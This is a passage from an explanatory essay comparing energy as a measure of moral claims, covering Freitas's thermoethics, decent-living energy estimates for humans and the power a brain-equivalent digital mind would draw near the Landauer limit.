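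Both economists still thought physical quantities mattered. *The Role of Energy and Entropy in Economic Thought* (2026) places them in a tradition concerned with physical limits, in which capital and labour can only partly substitute for materials and useful work. Costanza reports that Daly wanted governments to tax labour and income less and the flow of resources through the economy more. Under this approach, a society can use a physical measure to limit its total resource use and let prices help settle who uses the resources and for what.

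### Equal shares that people can trade

Two British proposals combined a physical limit with trade. In the 1990s the policy analyst David Fleming proposed what became known as Tradable Energy Quotas. A government would set a national limit on emissions from fuel and lower it each year. Every adult would receive an equal number of free units, and businesses and public bodies would buy the rest at auction. Anyone buying petrol, gas or electricity would also hand over units in proportion to the carbon dioxide released. People who used less than their share could sell their spare units to those who needed more. In the early 2000s the researchers Mayer Hillman and Tina Fawcett developed personal carbon allowances, which worked in much the same way but covered only individuals, for their household energy and travel, including flights.

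Fleming and the technocrats both started from equal shares for adults, but they disagreed about whether people could trade them. The technocrats banned trade because they feared that wealth would collect in a few hands. Fleming allowed it because people's needs differ, and someone in a small, well-insulated flat has spare units that someone in a draughty farmhouse badly needs. But with trade, equal shares may not stay equal for long, since a poor person can sell units they need for heating to a rich one.

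David Miliband, then Britain's environment secretary, took up personal carbon allowances in 2006. Two years later the government stopped work on the idea after its own preliminary study judged it to be ahead of its time and estimated that a national scheme would cost between £700 million and £2 billion to set up and £1–2 billion a year to run. A parliamentary committee criticized that decision, and an all-party group of politicians backed Fleming's version in 2011, but neither changed the policy. The Finnish city of Lahti later ran a voluntary trial that covered only travel. No country has adopted either scheme for its whole population, so there is little evidence about how people would trade such shares. The British objections were mostly about cost and public acceptance, and they don't show that a physical quantity can't be divided equally.

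Despite its name, Fleming's scheme counts carbon, not energy. A kilowatt-hour from a coal-fired power station would require about a kilogram's worth of units, while one from a wind farm would require almost none. Philosophers dispute whether equal emission shares are fair, but the scheme at least measures use of something scarce, the carbon dioxide that people can release before the climate becomes too warm. If digital minds joined such a scheme and ran on solar power, they could multiply almost without limit while using very little of their allowances. The scheme would not count the energy and land they took from everyone else.

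### Freitas's thermoethics

In all these schemes, energy or carbon measures what a party uses or receives, but Robert Freitas (1979) used negentropy to rank the parties themselves. He wanted moral rules that would hold between humans and any aliens they might meet. He thought Kant's ethics was inadequate for this because it divides creatures into rational and non-rational and leaves no room for minds of a higher order than ours. In *Xenology*, he proposed a "thermoethics" based on the entropy law. Its first principle is that all living beings should act to minimize the total entropy of the universe. From this he derived that beings of equal negentropy have equal rights, and that "the more negentropic an entity, the greater are its rights" and the deeper its responsibilities.

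Freitas took part of the idea from the physicist Robert Lindsay, who had urged everyone to increase the order in their surroundings as vigorously as possible. Ordinary morality seemed to follow, since lying fills other people's heads with useless data, sloth contributes no order, and murder destroys a great deal of it. Freitas held that a race should first avoid destroying order, then preserve it, and then create more if it can do so without harm. The last duty included a Rule of Submission, which said that a race should willingly submit to what a more negentropic race does to it, as long as the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered.

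Freitas compared a man with a tree to show what unequal standing would mean. Both run on about 100 watts, but the man processes data at least ten billion times faster. If the man read a book a month, the tree would read one word every 8,000 years. Freitas concluded that humans have a limited right to exploit trees, and that forests have a duty to submit voluntarily. He held that humans must act as trustees and preserve the trees' order, except where using the trees would increase the total order in the living universe.

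Humans might one day be in the tree's position. In a later article, *Xenopsychology*, Freitas (1984) defined a Sentience Quotient as the logarithm of *I/M*, where *I* is the number of bits a brain processes per second and *M* is its mass in kilograms. A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and processes at least 1,000 bits per second, which gives humans a score of 13. Freitas calculated that minds made of superconducting switches could score 23. That puts them ten orders of magnitude above humans, the same gap he had earlier put between the man and the tree. He also suggested that such machines might develop a broader kind of awareness than consciousness. If they did, his rules would seem to give them a right to exploit humans, subject to the duties of a trustee, and humans would be expected to submit gracefully.

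This argument doesn't depend on energy. The man and the tree use the same number of watts, so a measure based on energy use would rank them equally, and the Sentience Quotient divides by mass, not power. Negentropy in the physicist's sense doesn't rank them as Freitas wants either. A tree containing half a tonne of dry wood holds roughly 9,000 megajoules of free energy and a human body probably holds less than 1,000, so if rights increased with stored free energy, the tree would be entitled to exploit the man.

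His first principle has a similar problem. A man's body heat constantly adds to the world's entropy. A growing tree also produces entropy, but it stores a little of the sunlight's free energy as wood, whereas bare ground would have turned the same sunlight straight into heat. The man lives by using up the free energy that plants have stored. Freitas could reply that he means information and complexity, not fuel, but then he needs a way to measure them. Costanza and Neill (1984) suggested using embodied energy as an index of order, just as the energy needed to pump water uphill indicates how much energy the reservoir stores. The index works only if the pumps are equally efficient. A wasteful upbringing would make the same person appear more orderly, just as a leaky pump increases the energy needed to fill the same reservoir.

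Processing speed is a more plausible basis for rank, but Freitas did not rely on it alone. On his scale, the brains of rotifers (microscopic animals that live in water), honeybees and humans are about equally efficient, so a rule that gave rights in proportion to the score would give a bee roughly the same rights as a person. He therefore said the real test is what kind of awareness a being has, and that a high score is necessary for a higher kind but does not guarantee it. In his view, animals on Earth ten million years ago already scored about as high as we do but were not yet conscious in the human way, and visiting aliens could have taken the planet for their own use. This test makes his theory more sensible, but it also means that awareness decides who has which rights and the physical quantity is only rough evidence of awareness.

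Even a perfect measure of order would not have given Freitas the rights he wanted. He gets from physics to ethics by assuming that life has a mission to bring order to the universe, but the second law of thermodynamics does not imply such a mission. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes a useful check on such arguments, the Difference Test, which says that anyone who gives one kind of being more moral consideration than another should be able to name a relevant difference between them. Freitas can name a difference of ten orders of magnitude in data processing, but he has to explain why it is relevant, since a computer that forecasts the weather does not gain a claim on our electricity when somebody installs a faster processor.

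Feelings are a more familiar candidate for a measure of value. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights* discusses the film *E.T.*, whose stranded alien has a full range of human-like feelings, including homesickness. Audiences side with him without considering how fast he can process information. Most of us also think that a man matters more than a tree. Freitas could have explained this without mentioning entropy by giving the obvious reason, that the man can suffer and the tree, as far as anyone knows, cannot.

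## How much energy does a human life take?

Freitas estimated the man's power use at about 100 watts, the same as the tree's. That is a good estimate for a human body, but hardly anyone can live on that much unless farmers, builders and power companies use much more energy on their behalf. Moving the system boundary outward from the brain one step at a time helps show how much more.

### The brain and the body

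In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman puts the brain's power use at 20 watts and the whole body's at 100. The whole-body figure follows from a diet of 2,065 kilocalories a day. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, that diet supplies 8.64 million joules, which averages 100 joules per second, or 100 watts, over the 86,400 seconds in a day.

Diets vary too little to matter much here. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020) allow 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories per person a day, depending on how many children and old people a country has. That is 97 to 104 watts. YES! Magazine's *Energy, Housing, Food, Water* (2021) gives 2,353 kilocalories for an average adult, or 114 watts. MacKay's rounder figure was 125 watts. Dyson's 200 watts would take more than 4,100 kilocalories a day, far more than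 most people eat.

The brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's total. Nobody could live on a share that small, because a brain without a heart and lungs dies within minutes. Someone might still argue that a human's share should cover only the brain, since the brain does the thinking and feeling and a digital mind has no other organs to support. The 20-watt figure is useful for comparing a brain with a bare processor, as long as we also leave out the processor's cooling and power supply.

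### Getting food to the body

Late Stone Age foragers used about 5 gigajoules (5 billion joules) of energy per person per year, or about 160 watts, according to an estimate that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite. This includes the food they ate and the wood they burned to cook it. Humans can therefore survive on very little energy beyond what their bodies use. But foraging could support less than 1% of the present population, so the rest need farms.

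Farming takes little energy if people mostly eat plants. Frierson's *How Much Power Do We Need?*, a textbook chapter that works through the calculations of Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, reports that each calorie of plant food now takes 0.25 to 0.33 calories of energy to grow, including fertilizer, tractor fuel and the manufacture of machinery. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that farmers could reduce this to 0.2 calories. Dairy products take six times as much energy per calorie as plants, poultry and eggs 11 times as much, and beef 24 times. Even at the 0.2 figure for plants, a person who ate only beef would need 480 watts of farm energy to supply a 100-watt body.

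The diet in the model includes 12 kilograms of meat a year, half the present world average. Animal products provide 7% of the diet's calories but take 44% of the energy used to grow the food. Growing an adult's food takes 28 watts. Distribution, including packaging and shop refrigerators, takes another 42 watts, processing 14 and transport only 3. Cooking adds 10 watts, a refrigerator at home 6, and food that people throw away 13. The total is 116 watts for an adult, or 109 for an average person once children's smaller meals are included.

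So even an efficient food system uses slightly more than a joule of fuel and electricity for every joule that people eat. Together, the food and the system that delivers it take about 210 watts. Present systems use more. The model assumes that people waste 15% of their food, but some estimates put present waste as high as 50%. It also assumes that transporting food takes half as much energy as it does today. In wealthy countries, processing, distributing and cooking food takes three to four times as much energy as growing it.

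### What a decent life takes

People also need homes, hospitals and transport. To decide how much of these to count, most recent studies start from a list of "decent living standards" that Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published in 2018. To be on the list, an item must meet at least one basic need and not prevent other people from meeting theirs. It must also be either the only way to meet that need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer. The list includes refrigerators and phones.

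Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculated the energy needed to provide the items on this list for each of 119 countries. They multiplied the quantity of each item a person needs by the energy required per unit, then added up the results. For example, they allow 20 litres of hot water per person per day. Heating a litre takes between 96 and 220 kilojoules, depending on how cold the local supply is, so hot water requires between 22 and 51 watts per person. For durable goods, they also spread the energy used in manufacturing over the years the product lasts.

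This standard of living is modest but not primitive. Four people share a 60-square-metre home that stays at about 20 °C all year and has a cooker, a refrigerator and a laptop. Everyone over ten has a phone. Each person gets 50 litres of clean water a day and, each year, four kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel, depending on how densely populated the country is. Children go to school from age 5 to 19. There are eight hospital beds per thousand people, with 200 square metres of hospital floor space per bed.

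The average need is 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or 485 watts. Frierson divides this, in rounded figures, into 100 watts each for food and travel, 50 each for health care and hygiene, 45 for shelter, 20 each for clothing and information technology, and 10 for education. The remaining 90 watts go to shops, freight and building power supplies. Needs vary with climate and population density, so national totals range from about 410 to 580 watts per person. Rwanda needs 428 watts per person, while Kyrgyzstan, with cold winters and long distances to travel, needs 583.

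A household's own meters would not record most of this energy. Frierson estimates that 66 to 136 watts are used in the home, and the rest goes to farms, factories, vehicles and public buildings. The energy used for travel also varies widely by mode of transport. Travelling a thousand kilometres a year by train or bus takes an average of about 9 watts, including the energy used to make the vehicles. Flying the same distance takes 37 watts, nearly as much as the model's total for shelter.

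The 485 watts exclude the energy in the food itself, so a ledger of everything a person receives should add the body's 100 watts, for a total of about 585. The 485 watts already include about 13 watts for communication networks and data centres. If digital minds run in the same data centres, the ledger should not assign them electricity it has already assigned to the humans who use the services.

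### How firm is the figure of 500 watts?

To estimate how little energy a decent life could take, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assumed the most efficient technology available, no luxury consumption, and the replacement of every home, school and hospital in the world with a well-insulated new one. The average rises to about 820 watts with less advanced technology, and to about 760 with smaller households, more meat, more flying and other increases in demand. With both changes it reaches roughly 1,270 watts, which is about what Cuba uses per person and close to the 1,300 watts that YES! Magazine attributes to an International Energy Agency plan for meeting the United Nations' development goals.

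Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) reached a similar total by a somewhat different method. *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world* uses household surveys and development statistics to find out who lacks decent housing, food, health care, education and transport, then calculates the energy needed to build what is missing and keep everything running. After 2040, a decent life for everybody would take 156 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), or about 490 to 550 watts per person for a population of nine to ten billion. In a Carbon Brief article about the study, *Energy needed to eradicate poverty 'compatible with climate goals'* (2021), the team gives a range between countries of 9 to 36 gigajoules per person a year, or 285 to 1,140 watts.

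This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams used Rao and Min's standards and Rao worked on both studies. The studies also disagree about where the energy goes, with travel taking almost half of the total in Kikstra and colleagues' study but only about a fifth in the other. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 studies that use the standards and found that estimates vary most for transport. If one study has overestimated travel and the other has underestimated something else, the similar totals are partly a coincidence.

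A newer model gives a better estimate of the energy a decent life takes with current technology. In *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios*, Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person needed 17 to 35 gigajoules a year in 2020, or about 540 to 1,110 watts, depending on the country. With rapid gains in efficiency, this would fall to between 285 and 730 watts by 2040. An estimate from 1985, which assumed fewer goods and older technology, was about 1,000 watts. These estimates, published forty years apart, differ by a factor of about four at most.

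The main challenge comes from McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*. They asked how much energy it would take to meet Rao and Min's standards if the economy stayed as it was and people bought less. They drew up a budget for a decent life in Britain, then traced the energy behind every purchase using input-output tables for 2012, the method Costanza had used. They estimated 89 gigajoules per person per year, or 2,820 watts, nearly six times the figure of Millward-Hopkins and colleagues.

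McElroy and O'Neill attribute the lower estimates partly to what they leave out, such as government and community services. But their own decent-living budget also omits police, courts, furniture and insurance, so this cannot explain most of the gap. Much of it must come from the difference between the best possible equipment and the factories, buildings and vehicles that supplied Britain in 2012. The choice of method also contributes. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that adding up a list of goods tends to give too low a total, because researchers are more likely to forget an essential good or cut a supply chain short than to count something twice.

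Few Britons would accept the decent-living budget. It provides no computer, no meals out and only nine years of schooling. McElroy and O'Neill therefore drew up a second budget, based on the standard of living that groups of British residents had agreed was the minimum acceptable. It adds larger homes for families, universities, better health care, holidays within Britain, the civil parts of government and the replacement of worn-out buildings and machines. This "good life" takes 165 gigajoules a year, or 5,230 watts.

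The figure of about 500 watts is therefore best read as an engineering target. Neither human biology nor a reasonable list of needs requires thousands of watts, but no country has yet shown that those needs can be met with so little. *Securing decent living standards for all while reducing global energy use* (2021) reports that every country where most people have decent living standards uses much more energy per person than the climate could sustain if everyone used that much. With today's houses and roads, anyone who had to live on 500 watts next year would be poor.

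### What people use now

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 72.9 gigajoules per person, or 2,310 watts. Supply per person averaged 8,570 watts in the United States, 3,690 in the European Union, 850 in India and 450 in Africa. The American figure has fallen since MacKay put it at about 10,000 watts.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 485 watts for a decent life. The Energy Institute counts fuels roughly as they enter the energy system, including the heat that power stations waste. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues count final energy, meaning the electricity and fuel that reach users, because there is no natural way to assign a fuel input to a solar panel. According to Carbon Brief's article, the average person uses about 55 gigajoules of final energy a year, or 1,740 watts, which is between three and four times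 what the most efficient decent life would take.

Even final energy includes a lot of waste. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* estimates that roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost in combustion. Some of that loss happens in power stations, before the point where final energy is measured, but much of it happens later, in car engines and boilers. Electric cars avoid most of that later loss, which is one reason a decent life could take so much less energy than people use today.

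The national averages have two other gaps. They cover only commercially traded fuels, so they leave out food and the firewood that many poor households gather. The average for eastern Africa, about 140 watts, is lower than the foragers' 160 only because the foragers' total includes both. The averages also count energy where it is used, not where the goods end up. Britain's average of 2,870 watts is almost the same as the 2,820 that McElroy and O'Neill calculated for a minimally decent life there, but Britons live better than this suggests because their imports take a great deal of energy to make, and that energy is counted in the countries that make them.

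Energy use also varies widely around the average. *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2026) combined estimates for 6.1 billion people. Almost three billion used less than 18 gigajoules of final energy a year each, or 570 watts, and accounted for 9% of the total. The top 1.7% each used more than 300 gigajoules a year, or 9,500 watts, and accounted for a third of the total. About nine million people used more than 63,000 watts each. Bento and colleagues calculate that raising everyone to a decent level would take about 68 exajoules a year, around 15% of the world's final energy use in 2023.

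Using present consumption to measure what humans are owed would reward the people who already use the most, and would count a lot of energy that does little for anyone's life. Studies that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues reviewed found that measures such as life expectancy stop improving much once energy supply passes 100 to 150 gigajoules per person a year, or 3,200 to 4,800 watts. The average American is well above that range. But the studies compared whole countries, so they do not show that any particular American could cut back without hardship. For example, someone who lives 40 kilometres from work and has no bus service needs petrol to get there.

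### Should sunlight on the fields count?

The figures so far leave out the sunlight that supplied the 100 watts in a person's food. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and each square metre receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night and the seasons. One person's share of cropland therefore receives about 400,000 watts, which is about 4,000 times what the body uses and nearly 50 times what the average American uses in fuel and electricity. This figure is rough because some of the cropland grows animal feed, cotton and biofuel, and because it excludes pasture.

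The case for counting this sunlight is that a field of wheat keeps the land from other uses. Solar panels that turned 20% of the light into electricity could produce up to 80,000 watts on the same 2,000 square metres, if they covered all of it. That would supply the 485 watts of a decent life to about 165 people, or one person for every 12 square metres of panels, though they would still need food. When energy comes from the sun, food takes far more sunlight than anything else a person needs, and counting it as 100 watts hides this.

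On the other hand, the sun shines on the field whether or not anybody farms it. A farmer who plants wheat deprives others of 400,000 watts only by occupying the land. Most of the light warms the soil or evaporates water, as it would on a meadow. Sunlight is also not scarce overall. Shulman puts the amount reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the world's cropland receives less than 2% of that.

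The ledger would also need to count sunlight consistently. The Energy Institute measures solar power by the electricity that panels produce, not by the light that falls on them. If the ledger did the same for panels but counted all the light on fields, it would count the inefficiency of plants against humans but ignore the inefficiency of panels. Counting the light in both cases would be fairer, but it would hardly help humans, because a joule of electricity would then require five joules of sunlight, while a joule of food would still require about 4,000.

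It makes more sense to record the land separately, because land is what people compete for. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues treat land as a separate requirement, alongside water and materials, in *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*. If someone proposed replacing a person's wheat with solar panels, the relevant loss from keeping the wheat would be the electricity the panels could have produced, at most 80,000 watts, not the full 400,000 watts of sunlight. On a hillside where nobody wants panels, the loss would be close to zero.

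### What a person needs and what people consume

In most places, people need more than food to survive. Adding the model's 45 watts for shelter and 50 for hygiene to the 210 watts for food gives about 300 watts, assuming the most efficient technology. The line between surviving and living decently is not sharp, since many people would die young without the 50 watts for health care. The table's figures are all rates of use in a single year, so they exclude the energy that went into raising an adult.

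| | What it covers | Watts per person | What kind of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Brain alone, which nobody can live on | 20 | Food |
| Survival | Whole body | 100 | Food |
| Survival | A forager's food and cooking | 160 | Food and firewood |
| Survival | Food and an efficient system to supply it | 210 | Food, fuel and electricity |
| Survival | The same, with efficient shelter, clean water and sanitation | 300 | Food, fuel and electricity |
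| Decent life | Most efficient technology | 485 (410–580 by country) | Final energy; add 100 for the food itself |
| Decent life | Technology of 2020 | 540–1,110 by country | Final energy |
| Decent life | British supply chains of 2012 | 2,820 | All energy behind purchases |
| Good life | Minimum acceptable to British residents, same supply chains | 5,230 | All energy behind purchases |
| Present consumption | World average | 1,740 | Final energy |
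| Present consumption | World average | 2,310 | Energy supply, traded fuels only |
| Present consumption | European Union average | 3,690 | Energy supply, traded fuels only |
| Present consumption | United States average | 8,570 | Energy supply, traded fuels only |
| Land, recorded separately | Sunlight on 2,000 square metres of cropland | 400,000 | Sunlight |

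## How much energy does a digital mind take, now and near the Landauer limit?

A human body takes about 100 watts whether its owner is solving equations or watching television. A program has no such fixed metabolism. Its power depends on how much computing it does each second and on how much computing its hardware gets from a joule:

*P = C/η*

Here *P* is the power in watts, *C* is the number of operations per second the mind needs, and *η* is the number of operations the hardware performs per joule. An operation usually means a floating-point operation, which is one step of basic arithmetic on two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Engineers know *η* to within a factor of ten or so, but estimates of *C* differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

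### How much computing equals one brain?

Nobody has built a digital mind that everyone recognizes as one, so most estimates of *C* start from the human brain. A brain-equivalent is the estimated computing power needed to match one brain. It is a rough measure, because a computer with that much power may run no mind at all, and a mind with interests might need much less.

The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts about how many operations per second would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can perform, even if fewer might also be enough. His shorter account, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows that a certain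 number of bricks is enough, but a cleverer design might use half as many.

Carlsmith relied mainly on a count of the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A neuron fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arrive at synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Learning also takes computing, because it changes the strength of synapses, but he thought the same allowance would probably cover it. The brain contains roughly as many glia (cells that support neurons) as neurons, and some glia process information too. But by one estimate he cites, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so glia probably don't do most of the brain's computing.

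Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, which neuroscientists understand unusually well. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's signals need far more computing and imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave these figures less weight because the retina is specialized tissue that probably learns less than the rest of the brain. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that those tasks require more than 10²¹.

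Newer work has not narrowed the range. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, with 10¹⁶ as a central value. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counts one operation for each signal at a synapse and assumes 0.7 signals per second, which gives between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴. At the other extreme, Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, arrive at 6.24 × 10¹⁸. They simulated small clusters of neurons, found long repeating patterns of activity that could store information, and calculated what a whole brain of 86 billion neurons could do if it were organized this way. Some of their main results come from clusters of five or ten neurons.

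The disagreement is mostly about which processes in a neuron matter for thinking. Counting only the signals that cross synapses gives the low figures. Adding the processing in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, raises the total, and adding slower chemical signals raises it further. One estimate for simulating every molecule in real time is 4 × 10²⁹, but reproducing a thought presumably doesn't require that much detail.

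### What a brain-equivalent draws in 2026

Sharma takes 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic figure for the hardware that runs AI in 2026. At that efficiency, a brain-equivalent draws 1 kilowatt if it needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10 kilowatts if it needs 10¹⁶ and 100 kilowatts if it needs 10¹⁷. Ten kilowatts is slightly more than the 8.57 kilowatts of fuel and electricity that the average American uses.

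Manufacturers advertise higher efficiencies. Nvidia's B200 chip peaks at about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Its successor, the R200, can perform 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers while drawing about 2 kilowatts, or 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Sharma discounts these peaks because working chips are delayed by data transfer, need cooling and are rarely fully used. Efficiency also depends on the precision of the numbers. El Capitan, a supercomputer that uses 64-bit numbers for scientific work, performs only 5.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, about a four-hundredth of the R200's peak. A digital mind probably wouldn't need such precision, since a synapse seems to store only about 4.7 bits.

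Sharma's assumption of about 10¹² operations per joule can be roughly checked against Litowitz and colleagues' figure of 1.8 joules per token. A language model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). A model that uses a trillion parameters per token would therefore perform about 10¹² operations per joule, which matches Sharma's figure. One that uses 100 billion would perform only a tenth as many. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so we can't tell which is closer, but the check suggests that Sharma's figure is more likely to be too high than too low for machines that produce text.

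### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares brains and language models by the energy each uses to produce a word, which avoids having to decide what counts as an operation in a neuron. People converse at about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses 20 watts, so a spoken word takes about 6 joules. Using public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, and counting two tokens to a word, he found that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

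The figure of 6 joules assumes that the person never stops talking. Somebody who talks for two hours a day uses about 70 joules of brain energy per spoken word. But the brain also handles vision, balance and keeping the body alive, and much of its thinking never becomes speech. Olin-Ammentorp argues that these activities are not optional for a brain, so their energy belongs in the total. By the same reasoning, if a model writes thousands of words of hidden reasoning before a short answer, the energy used for all of those words should count toward the answer's total.

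At 1.8 joules per token, a language model that talked at a human pace would draw about 12 watts. If that model were a mind, it would already run on less power than a human brain. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, it would draw roughly a hundred to ten thousand times as much power as the model. This gap comes from uncertainty about what a mind is, so better measurements of chips won't close it.

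The low energy per word also depends on batching, which means processing many conversations together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. With batching, it reads them once and uses them for every conversation in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token roughly as

*E = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b*

where *b* is the number of conversations, *k* is the energy needed to read the parameters and *m* is the energy for each conversation's own calculations.

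*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives figures of about 5 trillionths of a joule for reading one bit from main memory and about 0.15 trillionths for one 16-bit operation. CMOS is the technology used in nearly all present chips. For a model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, *k* is therefore about 4 joules, and *m*, for 200 billion operations, is about 0.03 joules. A single conversation would use about 4 joules per token, but in a batch of a hundred, each conversation would use about 0.07 joules per token. Real systems use more, since the calculation leaves out most of the chip. Very large batches also make everyone wait longer for each token.

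A digital mind can save energy in this way only if others are using the same parameters at the same time, as copies of one program could. A mind whose experiences had changed its parameters would have to read them for itself alone, and by these figures it would use at least 8 joules per word, more than a person uses per word in conversation. Batching also makes it unclear how much energy to attribute to each member of the batch. The hundredth conversation adds 0.03 joules per token to the total, but an equal split assigns it 0.07 joules per token.

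Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times as much as the AI chip with the most memory among the 170 he surveyed. If each chip draws about a kilowatt when busy, the chips needed to hold a mind with that much memory could draw between 200 kilowatts and 2 megawatts. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, reaches a similar result. One graphics processor from 2021 can do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory, so it takes about a thousand processors to hold the network. Those processors can then run a thousand copies at once. Sharing them among the copies would bring the power per mind back towards a kilowatt, though according to the essay, moving all the data between chips takes a great deal of extra energy.

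### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

The Landauer limit sets a floor under all of these figures, as long as the computer erases information. A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the limit comes from. Let the molecule's presence in the left half stand for 0 and its presence in the right half for 1. To erase the bit, we have to end with a 0 whichever value it had before. We remove the partition between the halves, so that the molecule wanders through the whole volume *V*, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule at temperature *T* exerts an average pressure of *kT/v* in a volume *v*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work we do on it is

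*W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2*

with the integral running from *V*/2 to *V*. The molecule's average energy depends only on its temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

No method can erase a bit with less energy, because the second law requires the surroundings to gain at least the entropy that the box loses, *k* ln 2. At 300 K, the minimum energy, *kT* ln 2, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

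Turning this into a floor for a mind requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Open Philanthropy's summary calculates that 20 watts could pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The same power could support only about 10¹⁹ operations per second with the multiplier circuits in current computers, which implies that each operation erases about 700 bits. If an operation erased only 8 bits, the number of operations would rise to about 10²¹. With a round figure of 1,000 erasures, a mind that needs 10¹⁶ operations per second has a floor of

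10¹⁶ × 1,000 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 0.03 watts.

This is about 350,000 times less than the 10 kilowatts it would draw today.

| Estimate of the brain's computing | Operations per second | Power at 10¹² operations per joule | Floor, at 1,000 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10 watts | 0.00003 watts |
| Olin-Ammentorp, synaptic signals only | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 70 to 700 watts | 0.0002 to 0.002 watts |
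| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 0.003 watts |
| Sharma, central value | 10¹⁶ | 10 kilowatts | 0.03 watts |
| Sharma and Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 100 kilowatts | 0.3 watts |
| Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 6 megawatts | 18 watts |

### Why machines stay far above the limit

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, writes the energy of a computation as *E = F·N·kT* ln 2, where *N* is the smallest number of bits the task has to erase and *F* is an overhead factor for everything else, such as fetching data and coordinating the parts of the chip. For the 10-kilowatt brain-equivalent, *F* is about 350,000.

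Some of this overhead comes from making bits reliable. A stored bit needs an energy barrier to stop heat from flipping it, and the chance of an accidental flip at each opportunity is roughly e^(−*E/kT*) for a barrier of height *E*. If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2 high, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. Reducing the chance to 10⁻¹⁵ takes a barrier of about 35 *kT*, or 50 times the Landauer limit. At that rate, a mind that erases 10¹⁹ bits per second would still make 10,000 errors every second. Reducing this to one error every twelve days would take a barrier of about 83 times the limit. Ordinary circuits dissipate this energy whenever they switch, so in practice reliability multiplies energy use by 50 or 80. No law of physics requires this, because a device that worked slowly enough could recover most of the energy.

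Moving data takes much more energy than computing with it. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, sending one bit across a chip takes four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, and fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes more than 500 times as much. *Brain Efficiency* considers a brain-sized network whose connection strengths are stored in memory 3 centimetres from the processor. Reading them all a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts for the wiring alone. The brain avoids this because each synapse both stores its strength and does the calculation, so only the neurons' signals have to travel.

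Speed also takes energy. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Chips have typically run at up to about 1 volt, compared with 0.07 volts in the brain, so charging the same wire can take about 200 times as much energy. Engineers accept this because transistors switch faster and more reliably at higher voltages. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. *Brain Efficiency* interprets the brain's slowness as a way of saving energy, which leaves enough for an enormous memory.

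### How near is the brain to the limit?

If the brain already works close to the physical limits, no ordinary computer could do a brain's work on much less than 20 watts. If it is far from them, digital minds could eventually use thousands of times less energy than brains. Published estimates of the gap between the brain's energy use and the physical limits range from almost nothing to a factor of about a million.

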